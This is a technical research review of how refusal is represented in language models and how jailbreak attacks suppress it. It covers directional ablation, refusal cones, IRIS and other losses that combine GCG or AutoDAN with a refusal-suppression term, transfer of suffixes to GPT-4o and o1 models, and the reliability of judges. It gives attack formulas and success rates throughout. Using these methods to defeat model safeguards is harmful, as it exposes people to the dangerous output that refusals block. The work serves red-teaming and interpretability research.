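Directional ablation shows that refusal depends on a component of the activations, but not that any prompt can remove that component. Ablation edits the activations at every position, including those of the request's tokens, which a suffix can't change because it comes after them. From the suffix onwards, an attacker can produce only activations that result from some sequence of real tokens. There may be no suffix that produces the ablated activations, or only suffixes that a search would never find.

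Attack text can also have effects that removing the direction doesn't. On Llama 2 with its system prompt, GCG succeeded more often than removing the direction, although GCG had the advantage of a new suffix for each request. Kwon's attack is a clearer example. It adds text after the prompt, which leaves every activation in the prompt unchanged, but refusals on Qwen 2.5 1.5B still fell from 100% to 3%. An internal loss computed only at the last prompt token would not have changed.

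In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts can suppress a refusal direction as editing the activations does. They had found this direction by optimisation, and it works largely independently of the difference in means. They searched for suffixes using GCG with the standard output loss plus a term that rewards suppressing the direction. The suffixes greatly reduced the direction's presence in the activations and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction by editing. Real tokens can therefore produce something close to the edited state. The experiment can't show how many of the jailbreaks were due to the added term, because the output loss also optimised the suffixes for jailbreaking.

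### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues arrived at that direction by questioning whether the difference in means is the only vector that works. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to train a vector with three properties. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave harmless answers unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone with $N$ perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ is the set

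$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k b_k \;:\; \lambda_k \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

and every direction in it is supposed to control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The higher the dimension, the more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

Perpendicular vectors could still be two handles on the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a trained vector perpendicular to the difference in means, the difference in means also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

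$$\cos\big(h^{(\ell)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(h^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(h^{(\ell)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(h^{(\ell)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

where $h_{-\mu}$ is the activation when the model runs with $\mu$ removed. They trained several vectors to satisfy this approximately, and each still suppressed refusal far better than a random vector. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together beat removing the difference in means. One reservation is that a search for vectors that work when edited may turn up some that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. The GCG experiment answers this for one of them.

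Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, look for directions that lie close together. They fit a grid of 16 cluster centres to the activations on harmful prompts, then subtract the mean activation on harmless prompts from each centre to get 16 directions. They prove that a grid with a single centre converges to the harmful mean, up to an error that shrinks with the step size, so the difference in means is a special case of their method. Removing two to seven of the 16 directions suppressed refusal better than removing one. They chose which directions to remove with a search of up to 512 trials, using the judge's verdicts on validation prompts, and some of the gain may come from that search.

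Models may also have different directions for different reasons to refuse. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The manner of refusing varied with the vector. The one for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human, and the one for incomplete questions made it say briefly that it was confused.

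Removing the vectors showed clearer differences between the categories. Removing the vector derived from general safety prompts turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers on Qwen 7B, 14.1% on Llama 3 8B and 1.8% on Gemma 2 9B. With a vector derived from a mixture of all 11 categories, the figures were 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the low figures are hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the paper that removing the safety vector made refusals collapse on two safety datasets. Still, the mixed vector is a single direction, and removing it stopped most refusals of every kind.

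The dispute is partly about what "single" means. Arditi and colleagues found that one well-chosen vector is enough to suppress most refusals in most of these models. But the claim that it is the only vector with this effect, or that refusal has no other representation, can no longer be defended. An attack loss built on one vector can therefore reach its minimum while other components continue to cause refusals.

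### Harmfulness and refusal

The difference in means can also mix a request's harmfulness with the model's upcoming refusal, because the two usually occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished them by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's message, the activations for accepted harmful requests lay near those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, they lay near those for other accepted requests. The activations therefore reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

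Each position has its own direction, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to a harmless request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

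That is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm, because a refusal can also begin with a word like "No". A reader raised a related point in the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The research team replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to encode the output of refusal words, and that whether models have a broader concept of declining remains open.

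Zhao and colleagues found that for some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. This may explain why Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes heavily suppressed the refusal direction, a result they noted was in conflict with earlier work, which had found a model's representation of harmfulness almost unchanged by such suffixes. Both findings can be true if the two studies measured different things. How far the harmfulness and refusal directions differ depends on the layer. In *HARC* (2026), they were closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late ones.

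*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds a similar split among attention heads. Attacks suppress some safety-related heads, while others continue to carry information about harmful content. Disabling only eight of the suppressible heads raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 0% to over 95%. Like directional ablation, this experiment edits the model directly. It shows that refusal can depend on very few components, but not that a prompt can suppress all eight heads.

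### Smaller features and whole pathways

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view than a single average. Researchers train these small networks to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and many of the features have a recognisable meaning. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched for the features behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using seven categories of harmful request. They classed features that mattered in every category as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and those specific to some categories as harm features.

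Suppressing the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models. Suppressing random sets of features a hundred times larger reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Recognition of a harmful topic therefore appears to come before refusal and to drive it. Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. Refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama when the disguise worked, compared with 18% and 10% when it failed.

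This fits the account by Arditi and colleagues, but it isn't fully independent evidence for that account. Yeo and colleagues considered only features whose vectors lay close to the refusal direction, so they would have missed a mechanism that used a different direction. They also tested suffixes with readable words such as "fictional" rather than optimised gibberish, because GCG didn't work on either model.

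Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, argue against suppression as the explanation. For Llama 2 7B, they drew graphs in which each link estimates how much one feature contributes to another. The weight $A(p; x)$ of a path $p$ on prompt $x$ is the product of the weights of its links. For a harmless prompt $x$ and an attack prompt $\tilde x$, they define path rerouting as the average, over the 20 strongest paths, of

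$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde x) - A(p; x)|}{A(p; x) + \epsilon}$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. Across 30 pairs of prompts, rerouting correlated with the attack's success ($r = 0.461$, $p = 0.010$). A count of suppressed features did not ($r = -0.127$), and neither did two other measures. Wagle and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks go around a model's safety mechanisms and leave them active.

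The data can't support that conclusion. Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded, and the graphs cover at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers. A more serious problem is that the comparison prompt was a harmless request, such as one about cooking, and the suppression count includes only features that were active on it. Features that produce refusals would hardly be active there, so the count would miss their loss. The correlation comes mostly from prompts that drift from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Rerouting was exactly zero on all 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, although 42 of those attacks succeeded. Wagle and colleagues also switched off the three strongest new features in each of the four successful attacks, but the model still didn't refuse in any of them.

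## Adding a refusal-suppression term to the output loss

In April 2025, Huang and colleagues published IRIS, an attack loss that rewards a target response in the model's output and penalises activations along the refusal direction. IRIS replaces only the loss, and they ran it with two existing searches, GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten jailbreaks.

### The two terms and the weight between them

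With $\hat r$ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the loss of a suffix $s$ on a request $q$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}(s) = -(1-\beta)\,\log p(y^\star \mid q \oplus s) \;+\; \beta \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}(q \oplus s)} (\hat r \cdot h)^2$$

The first term has the same form as the standard output loss, but it replaces the target "Sure, here is" with an answer generated by an edited version of the model. Huang and colleagues remove the refusal direction from the model's activations, let the edited model answer the request, and use that answer as the target $y^\star$. Because the target is in the model's own wording, the attack doesn't have to elicit a phrase that the model would hardly ever use. The refusal direction also affects both terms of the loss, since removing it helped to produce the target.

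In the second term, $\mathcal{H}$ contains the activations of the last input token at every layer, and $\hat r \cdot h$ is an activation's projection, the distance it extends along the refusal direction. Because the projection is squared, the term is smallest when every projection is zero, and making a projection strongly negative raises the loss again. Directional ablation also sets the projection to zero, but at every position in the text, whereas the IRIS loss includes only the last input token.

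The formula uses the same $\hat r$ at every layer, so the attacker's choice of vector matters a lot. When Huang and colleagues removed various candidate vectors from Llama 3 8B by editing its activations, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the layer and how they had calculated the vector. They optimised suffixes with each of the two best candidates and kept the one that gave the better suffixes.

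The weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the output loss remains, and at 1 only the internal loss.

### A worked example

Suppose the search has to choose between two suffixes, and to keep the arithmetic short, suppose the second term has only one activation in it. With $\beta = 0.5$:

| Suffix | Target probability | Output loss | Projection | Squared projection | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
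| A | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 6 | 36 | 23.8 |
| B | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1 | 1 | 7.4 |

GCG with the output loss would keep A, which makes the target ten times as likely. With the combined loss, it would keep B, because B almost removes the refusal component.

B has the lower combined loss at any $\beta$ above about 0.06, because the squared projections differ by 35 and the output losses by only 2.3. This result depends on the scale of the model's activations. If they were ten times shorter, the projections would be 0.6 and 0.1, and their squares would differ by only 0.35. At $\beta = 0.5$ the combined losses would then be 5.9 for A and 6.9 for B, and B would have the lower loss only if $\beta$ were above 0.87.

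The internal term grows with the length of the activations and the number of layers, while the output term grows with the length of the target. A weight of one half therefore doesn't give the two terms equal influence, and the same $\beta$ can make the internal term dominant in one model and negligible in another.

### Success on Llama 3 and where it came from

Huang and colleagues tested IRIS on Llama 3 8B with 50 AdvBench requests. They optimised a separate 20-token suffix for each request and used Llama Guard 2 as the judge. IRIS with GCG succeeded on 29 requests (58%) and ordinary GCG on one (2%), a difference far larger than chance could explain. Both used the same search and 500 steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. AutoDAN also reached 2%, and SCAV, an attack that uses a classifier trained on the model's activations, reached 4%.

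However, the baseline is unusually low. Other researchers measured GCG's success rate on Llama 3 at 13% and 35%. Huang and colleagues kept a safety system prompt in place, which makes attacks much harder. In one of their checks, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 0% to 32% when they removed the prompt.

In the ablations, IRIS succeeded on 50% of requests with the standard target phrase and $\beta = 0.5$. A heavier weight on the internal term raised this to 56%, and the best version, which also used the new target text, reached 58%. Each request accounts for 2 percentage points, so the differences among the three IRIS versions are small. Most of the gain over GCG came before the target text changed, so the internal term is the most likely cause.

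The new text might still have a large effect by itself, because the ablation added it to a loss that already suppressed the refusal direction, and the two changes may overlap. Zhu and colleagues greatly raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 just by choosing better target phrases. Huang and colleagues don't report results for GCG with the new target text and no internal term. They included $\beta = 0$ among the five values they tried, but give success rates only for 0.5 and 0.75. They also seem to have chosen the settings on the same 50 requests they report results for, which would slightly inflate the final figure.

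A variant called IRIS-NO penalises the sparse autoencoder features that harmful requests activate, instead of the refusal direction. On Llama 3, it succeeded on 16% of requests and a combination of both internal terms succeeded on 30%, compared with 50% for the plain version. When Huang and colleagues tested the same suffixes on Llama 2, the plain version did worst, at 8%, while IRIS-NO succeeded on 20% and the combination on 32%.

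The internal term appears to have its intended effect inside the model. Huang, Shah and colleagues plotted the similarity between activations and the refusal direction at each layer in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper on the same attack. After the first few layers, harmful requests with a successful IRIS suffix looked much like harmless requests. But the plot includes only successful suffixes, and ordinary GCG suffixes that work have a similar effect. A plot of the failures would be more informative, because it would show whether some suffixes suppress the direction and still don't get an answer. Editing the direction out of Llama 3 succeeded on 94% of the requests, so the suffixes achieved much, but not all, of what editing can do.

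### Suffixes that work better on other requests

Huang and colleagues designed IRIS after a surprising result with ordinary GCG. They had made one suffix for each of 50 requests and then tried every suffix on every request. If $J(q_i, s_j)$ is 1 when suffix $s_j$ works on request $q_i$ and 0 otherwise, the $R = 50$ requests give three success rates:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} J(q_i, s_i), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{R^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} J(q_i, s_j), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{j}\, \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} J(q_i, s_j)$$

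The first uses each suffix only on the request it was made for. The second is what an attacker could expect from a randomly chosen suffix, and the third comes from the most successful suffix.

On Llama 2, the suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were optimised for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50 requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Surprisingly, even the average suffix had a higher success rate across all 50 requests than the suffixes had on their own requests. An attacker with a particular request in mind would therefore have done better to optimise for a different one. The best suffix in the set had often failed on the request it was made for.

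Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, also saw some suffixes fail on the request they were made for and succeed on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) measured how widely a suffix made for a single instruction works on others, and linked this to how strongly the suffix takes over the model's attention.

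Huang and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that GCG's suffixes are far from optimal and vary widely between runs, so picking the best of 50 exploits lucky runs. When they repeated the search with ten random seeds, the suffixes' success rates did differ considerably. They add that if GCG optimised perfectly, no shared suffix could beat the individual ones, but that would be true only if GCG optimised for the judge's verdict instead of a target phrase.

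Luck can't be the whole explanation, because suffixes from the five best source requests did significantly better over the ten seeds than those from the five worst. The third explanation is that the loss itself is poorly behaved. The search may get stuck in a bad local optimum when it attacks a request directly but do better on a similar, less direct problem, much as gradient masking misleads attacks on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues regard the success of IRIS as partial confirmation, since its new loss greatly improved results on the suffixes' own requests. But a new loss would also help if the old one gave usable gradients and ranked suffixes badly, so the result doesn't show which fault the old loss had.

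### Transfer to commercial models

The next test used suffixes optimised only on Llama 3 to attack systems that were available in 2024 and early 2025. For each attack, Huang and colleagues picked the best of its 50 suffixes and applied it to 50 AdvBench requests that had played no part in making or choosing it. The success rates were as follows:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
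|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| IRIS with GCG | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |
| SCAV | 72% | 54% | 60% | 70% |

IRIS improved both GCG and AutoDAN on all four models. On GPT-4o, it raised each search's success rate by 20 percentage points, but AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompts mattered more, since AutoDAN without IRIS did much better than GCG with it. SCAV, which also uses AutoDAN's search here, beat IRIS with GCG on every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4, SCAV also succeeded on one more request than IRIS with AutoDAN.

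The advantage of IRIS depends on how many suffixes the attacker may try. In the workshop paper, Huang and colleagues tested each suffix on GPT-4o, using only the request it was made for. IRIS with AutoDAN succeeded on 54% of requests, SCAV on 6% and AutoDAN alone on 2%. With the best single suffix from each attack, IRIS's lead over SCAV shrank to 16 points. In best-of-50 scoring, SCAV led by 92% to 86%. It also led under that scoring on the other three models they compared, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, though only by one or two requests. So IRIS seems to make good suffixes more common, which matters less to an attacker who can try all 50.

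Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not much safer. The best suffix from IRIS with AutoDAN succeeded on 48% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, 54% to o1-mini, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. SCAV's best suffix succeeded on only 40% of requests to o3-mini. Huang and colleagues also sorted 2,500 attempts on o1-mini by outcome. A separate filter blocked 1,023 before the model answered, the model refused 939, and 538 succeeded. A company can therefore use a filter to make such an attack succeed less often without changing the model, and an internal loss computed on Llama 3 contains no information about that filter.

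Some of the success rates depend on the judge. The same suffixes succeeded on 56% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o according to the HarmBench judge and 44% according to Llama Guard 2. On GPT-4, the rate was lower with the HarmBench judge (26%) than with Llama Guard 2 (32%).

Success varied widely among open models. Suffixes from IRIS with GCG, each used on the request it was made for, succeeded on 82% of requests to Vicuna, 90% to each of two versions of Mistral, and 8% to Llama 2. The workshop paper lists the same four transfer rates alongside a 50% success rate on Llama 3 itself, so they probably come from the version with the standard target phrase.

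*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) found much weaker transfer, even within a family of models. It optimised a universal suffix on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and a language model rewrote the suffix as readable text partway through. The suffix succeeded on 31.8% of test requests on that model, but on only one request in 22 on each of two other Gemma models. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success would have raised the first figure to 68.2%, because many of those answers were not harmful. The rewriting generally made the suffixes worse on this task, which may explain some of the difference from IRIS.

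### Does movement away from refusal explain transfer?

IRIS assumes that a suffix works on many requests because it turns off refusal in general, rather than just forcing one particular answer. Ball and colleagues tested whether movement along the refusal direction predicts which suffixes will work on new requests. For each of four models, they used ordinary GCG, with no internal term, to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, using different random seeds. They then tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on all 100 requests.

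Let $h(q)$ be the last token's activation for the request alone and $h(q \oplus s)$ the activation once the suffix is there. Apart from a constant factor, their two measures of a suffix's effect are

$$\text{push} = \hat r \cdot h(q) - \hat r \cdot h(q \oplus s), \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \big\lVert \Delta h - (\hat r \cdot \Delta h)\,\hat r \big\rVert$$

where $\Delta h = h(q \oplus s) - h(q)$. The push is the distance the activation moves back along the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift is the distance it moves sideways. Take the two-number activations used earlier, with $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$, and suppose a suffix moves a harmful request from $(7,-1)$ to $(3,1)$. The projection falls from 5 to 3, so the push is 2. The rest of the movement is $(-2.4, 3.2)$, an orthogonal shift of 4.

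Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a suffix would work on a request it wasn't made for. Besides the two measures, it includes the request's own projection on the refusal direction before any suffix. It also allows for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger for other reasons. They standardised the features, so the coefficients are comparable:

| Feature | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
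|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Request's own projection | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

With the other features at their average, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3 for a coefficient of 1.06 and by about 37 for a coefficient of 3.61. Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own projection mattered more. All the coefficients except −0.18 are statistically significant.

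The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Alone, it predicted success on all four models, but its effect became negative on two of them in the joint analysis. Suffixes that cause a large orthogonal shift probably also tend to push activations away from refusal. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation on any model, which fits the earlier finding that suffixes work on many requests besides their own.

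There is less evidence on transfer between models. Ball and colleagues tested one pair in both directions. Push again predicted success for suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that the regression found no significant effect of any feature.

These are correlations, so a large push could be a result of success rather than a cause. Ball and colleagues therefore added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2, tried six weights, and tested the new suffixes on 20 requests. The success rate rose from 1.38% without the term to 2.14% at the best weight, but fell to about 1% at the two largest weights. This drop is consistent with the worked example, since an internal term with too much weight dominates the loss, and the search then does little to make the target response likely.

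The improvement supports a modest causal role for push. A reward for orthogonal shift did about as well, raising the rate from 1.45% to 2.65%, although it was tested on only 2,000 trials per weight, compared with 40,000 for push. If moving activations orthogonally to the refusal direction helps just as much, the benefit may not be specific to that direction. The gain is also much smaller than the jump from 2% to 50% that Huang and colleagues report with the standard target phrase. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Ball and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, measured activations at one layer instead of all of them, and averaged over every pairing of suffix and request. Their term also keeps rewarding movement beyond zero, where the squared term in IRIS starts to penalise it.

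They also tested the prediction that a request with a smaller projection on the refusal direction is easier to jailbreak. They had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and compared the change in projection with the change in success rate. The correlation had the expected sign but was weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

### Choosing where the search starts

If successful suffixes all move activations in a similar way, an attacker could start from old suffixes without changing the loss. *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* (LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to GCG and embedding-space attacks in a method called Compliance Refusal Initialization (CRI). The paper tracks the average change in activations that an attack causes over a GCG run on Llama 2. The direction of this change at step 100 had a cosine similarity of 0.91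 with its direction at step 500, while the activations moved steadily further from refusal. GCG thus seems to find a direction early and then move the activations further along it.

CRI prepares a set $S$ of suffixes on training requests. For a new request, it starts from the one with the lowest loss:

$$s_0(q) = \arg\min_{s \in S} \mathcal{L}(s; q)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary output loss. Activations motivate the method, but the attack doesn't compute a projection or any other internal quantity. LeVi and colleagues treat a low initial loss as a sign that the suffix has already moved the request towards acceptance. Choosing a suffix this way takes one forward pass per candidate, whereas IRIS computes the internal term at every step of the search.

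They tested this with GCG on Llama 2, using 50 HarmBench requests and far fewer candidate swaps per step than usual. The attack succeeded on 50% of requests when it started from a row of exclamation marks (GCG's default). It succeeded on 78% when it started from a random choice among 25 prepared suffixes, and on 100% when it started from the one with the lowest loss. The last two results used the same 25 suffixes, so the difference between them is due to how the starting suffix was chosen.

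With the selected starting point, half of the requests needed at most two steps, compared with 122 for the random choice. The prepared suffixes must therefore have been close to working before the new search began, which is further evidence that suffixes made for one request work on others. The step counts exclude the computation used to prepare the 25 suffixes. A universal suffix optimised on all 25 training requests at once was a poor starting point, with a success rate of 58%.

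For a typical request, the initial loss had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of steps to success. This is weaker support for the output loss as a guide than it may seem, because LeVi and colleagues scored GCG's answers by phrase matching, and an answer that begins with the target phrase is likely to pass that test whether or not anything harmful follows.

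## Suppressing refusal with no output term

With $\beta$ set to 1, the IRIS loss would have no output term, and the search would optimize only for suppressing the refusal direction. Cakar and colleagues tested five losses of this kind on Llama 2 7B. None contains a target phrase, so none rewards the model for answering the request. The search can therefore remove refusal phrases without producing harmful answers, and in these tests it mostly did.

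### Five losses on one direction

Let $z_p^{(\ell)}$ be the projection of the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$ onto the refusal direction. The attacker chooses one layer $\ell^\star$ and one position $p^\star$. With $L$ layers and $N$ tokens in the prompt, the losses are as follows:

| Loss | Formula | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single | $\big(z_{p^\star}^{(\ell^\star)}\big)^2$ | one layer, one position |
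| Negative | $z_{p^\star}^{(\ell^\star)}$ | one layer, one position, with its sign |
| Layer | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\big(z_p^{(\ell^\star)}\big)^2$ | one layer, every position |
| Token | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\big(z_{p^\star}^{(\ell)}\big)^2$ | every layer, one position |
| All | $\frac{1}{LN}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\big(z_p^{(\ell)}\big)^2$ | every layer, every position |

The formulas first appeared in *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), a course paper by the same three researchers. They chose $\ell^\star$ as the layer whose direction best suppresses refusal when removed.

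Single and Negative are both computed from the same projection, but a token swap can lower one and raise the other. If a swap moves the projection from 2 to −3, the Single loss worsens from 4 to 9, while the Negative loss improves from 2 to −3. Single is lowest when the projection is zero, which is also the value directional ablation produces. If harmless prompts averaged −3 on some model, minimizing Single would move the activation away from theirs. Negative has no target value, so the search can keep lowering it by pushing the activation past anything that ordinary prompts produce.

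Coverage can also change which suffix the search keeps. A toy model with two layers and two positions has four projections. Suffix A brings the projection used in the Single loss to 0 and leaves the other three at 4. Suffix B leaves that projection at 2 and brings the other three to 1. The Single loss is 0 for A and 4 for B, so the search keeps A. The All loss is 12 for A and 1.75 for B, so the search keeps B.

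The Layer and All losses also include terms for the request's tokens, but a suffix can't change the activations there, so those terms only add a constant. The suffix can change only the activations at its tokens and at the template tokens after them. With a 20-token suffix and five template tokens, the last position accounts for one of the 25 variable terms in each layer. The All loss can therefore fall a long way while the activation from which the model begins its answer hardly changes.

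### The results on Llama 2

Cakar and colleagues ran GCG's search for 200 steps and made one universal suffix for each loss. They tested it on harmful requests that they had not used in the search. For comparison, they included the requests with no suffix, a suffix from ordinary GCG, and directional ablation, which needs no suffix. The figures are success rates according to each judge:

| Method | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
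|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |

Every internal loss did at least as well as GCG when measured by phrase matching, and the All loss came close to ablation. However, HarmBench scored none of the internal losses above 4%.

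The first row explains part of this. Even with no suffix, 39% of the answers passed the phrase test, presumably because Llama 2 often refuses in words that aren't on the list. With All, the phrase-matching rate rose by another 52 points and the HarmBench rate by one. Ablation also changed the model's wording, but most of the resulting answers were harmful.

A suffix can stop a model from using its stock refusals without getting it to comply. The success rates don't show how many of the other answers declined in different words, went off topic or made no sense.

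The two methods also act at different times. Ablation keeps removing the refusal direction while the model writes its answer. The internal losses cover only the prompt, so they do not select for a low projection after the first few words of the answer. The model could begin without a stock refusal and still go on to avoid the request. This would produce the pattern in the table, but testing it requires measuring the projection during the answers.

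For each method, Kehe and colleagues measured the distance between the activations with a suffix and those of the same requests under ablation. With no suffix, the distance was about 360, which is the size of the ablation edit itself. With a suffix, it was larger for every loss, ranging from about 380 for Negative to 430 for All, Token and GCG. The suffixes thus changed the activations much more than ablation does, and mostly in other ways. However, this total distance doesn't show how far the projection fell. The measurements also need some caution, because several of the cosine similarities reported with them are slightly above 1, which is mathematically impossible.

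### Could the judge explain the gap?

A large gap between two judges might mean that the stricter one misses real successes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 2,080 answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. GCG produced half of the answers and directional ablation produced the other half. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 GCG answers by hand and found 48 successes.

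The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of those 48 and wrongly added 6. On Llama 3, most of its misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Phrase matching missed only 7 but wrongly added 27. If the HarmBench classifier also caught just over half of the real successes for the All loss, the true rate would be about 2%. Llama Guard's figure is higher, at 9%, but still far below 91%. Even 9% may be too high, because Wan and colleagues found that a version of Llama Guard added far more false successes than it missed real ones.

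The judges also measure different things. Wan and colleagues explain that the HarmBench classifier checks whether the answer is a clear instance of the requested behaviour, while Llama Guard checks whether the text is unsafe. An answer could be unsafe without doing what the user asked, which may be why All did better with Llama Guard than with HarmBench.

Phrase matching can also underestimate harmful compliance, so its rate isn't an upper limit. For ablation on Llama 2, Wan and colleagues got 76.5% by phrase matching and 88.7% by HarmBench, whereas phrase matching gives the higher rate in the table above. Their list has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", which a long harmful answer could easily contain. Because the rate depends on the list, results from studies that use different lists can't be compared directly.

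### What a longer search might change

The 200-step budget is a bigger problem for the comparison with GCG. Kehe and colleagues thought it was too small for the search to converge. Ordinary GCG scored 0% on HarmBench in this experiment, whereas Arditi and colleagues report 20.0% on the same model, even with its system prompt, for GCG suffixes optimised over several requests. An advantage over GCG after so few steps shows at most that an internal loss changes the model's wording sooner.

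We also can't attribute the whole failure to the missing output term, because GCG had one and did no better on HarmBench. Huang and colleagues reached 50% on Llama 3 when they combined the two terms, but they searched for 500 steps and made a separate suffix for each request. A fair test of the output term would add it to the All loss and change nothing else.

Other experiments without an output term support the same conclusion. In the 2024 course project *Exploring the use of mechanistic interpretability to craft adversarial attacks*, Winninger adapted GCG to avoid the part of activation space associated with refusal, but found that this was not enough to produce a working attack.

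*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* gives a more informative comparison, in which a new suffix is optimised for 250 steps for each of 22 harmful requests to Gemma 2 2B. Two of its losses set a target for the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction, one at the last prompt token and the other at several template tokens. A third favours suffixes that reproduce activations steered away from refusal by adding a vector. The last row shows the results of applying that steering directly, with no suffix.

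| Method | Phrase matching | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, output loss | 36.4% | 13.6% |
| Cosine loss, last token | 100% | 4.5% |
| Cosine loss, several tokens | 100% | 22.7% |
| Reproducing steered activations | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Steering by direct edit | 81.8% | 50.0% |

The cosine loss at the last token removed the refusal phrases from all 22 answers, but only one answer was harmful. The gap is nearly the same as for the All loss, though the model and formula differ. Using several tokens raised the number of harmful answers to five. This suggests the choice of position matters, but the evidence is weak because there were so few requests.

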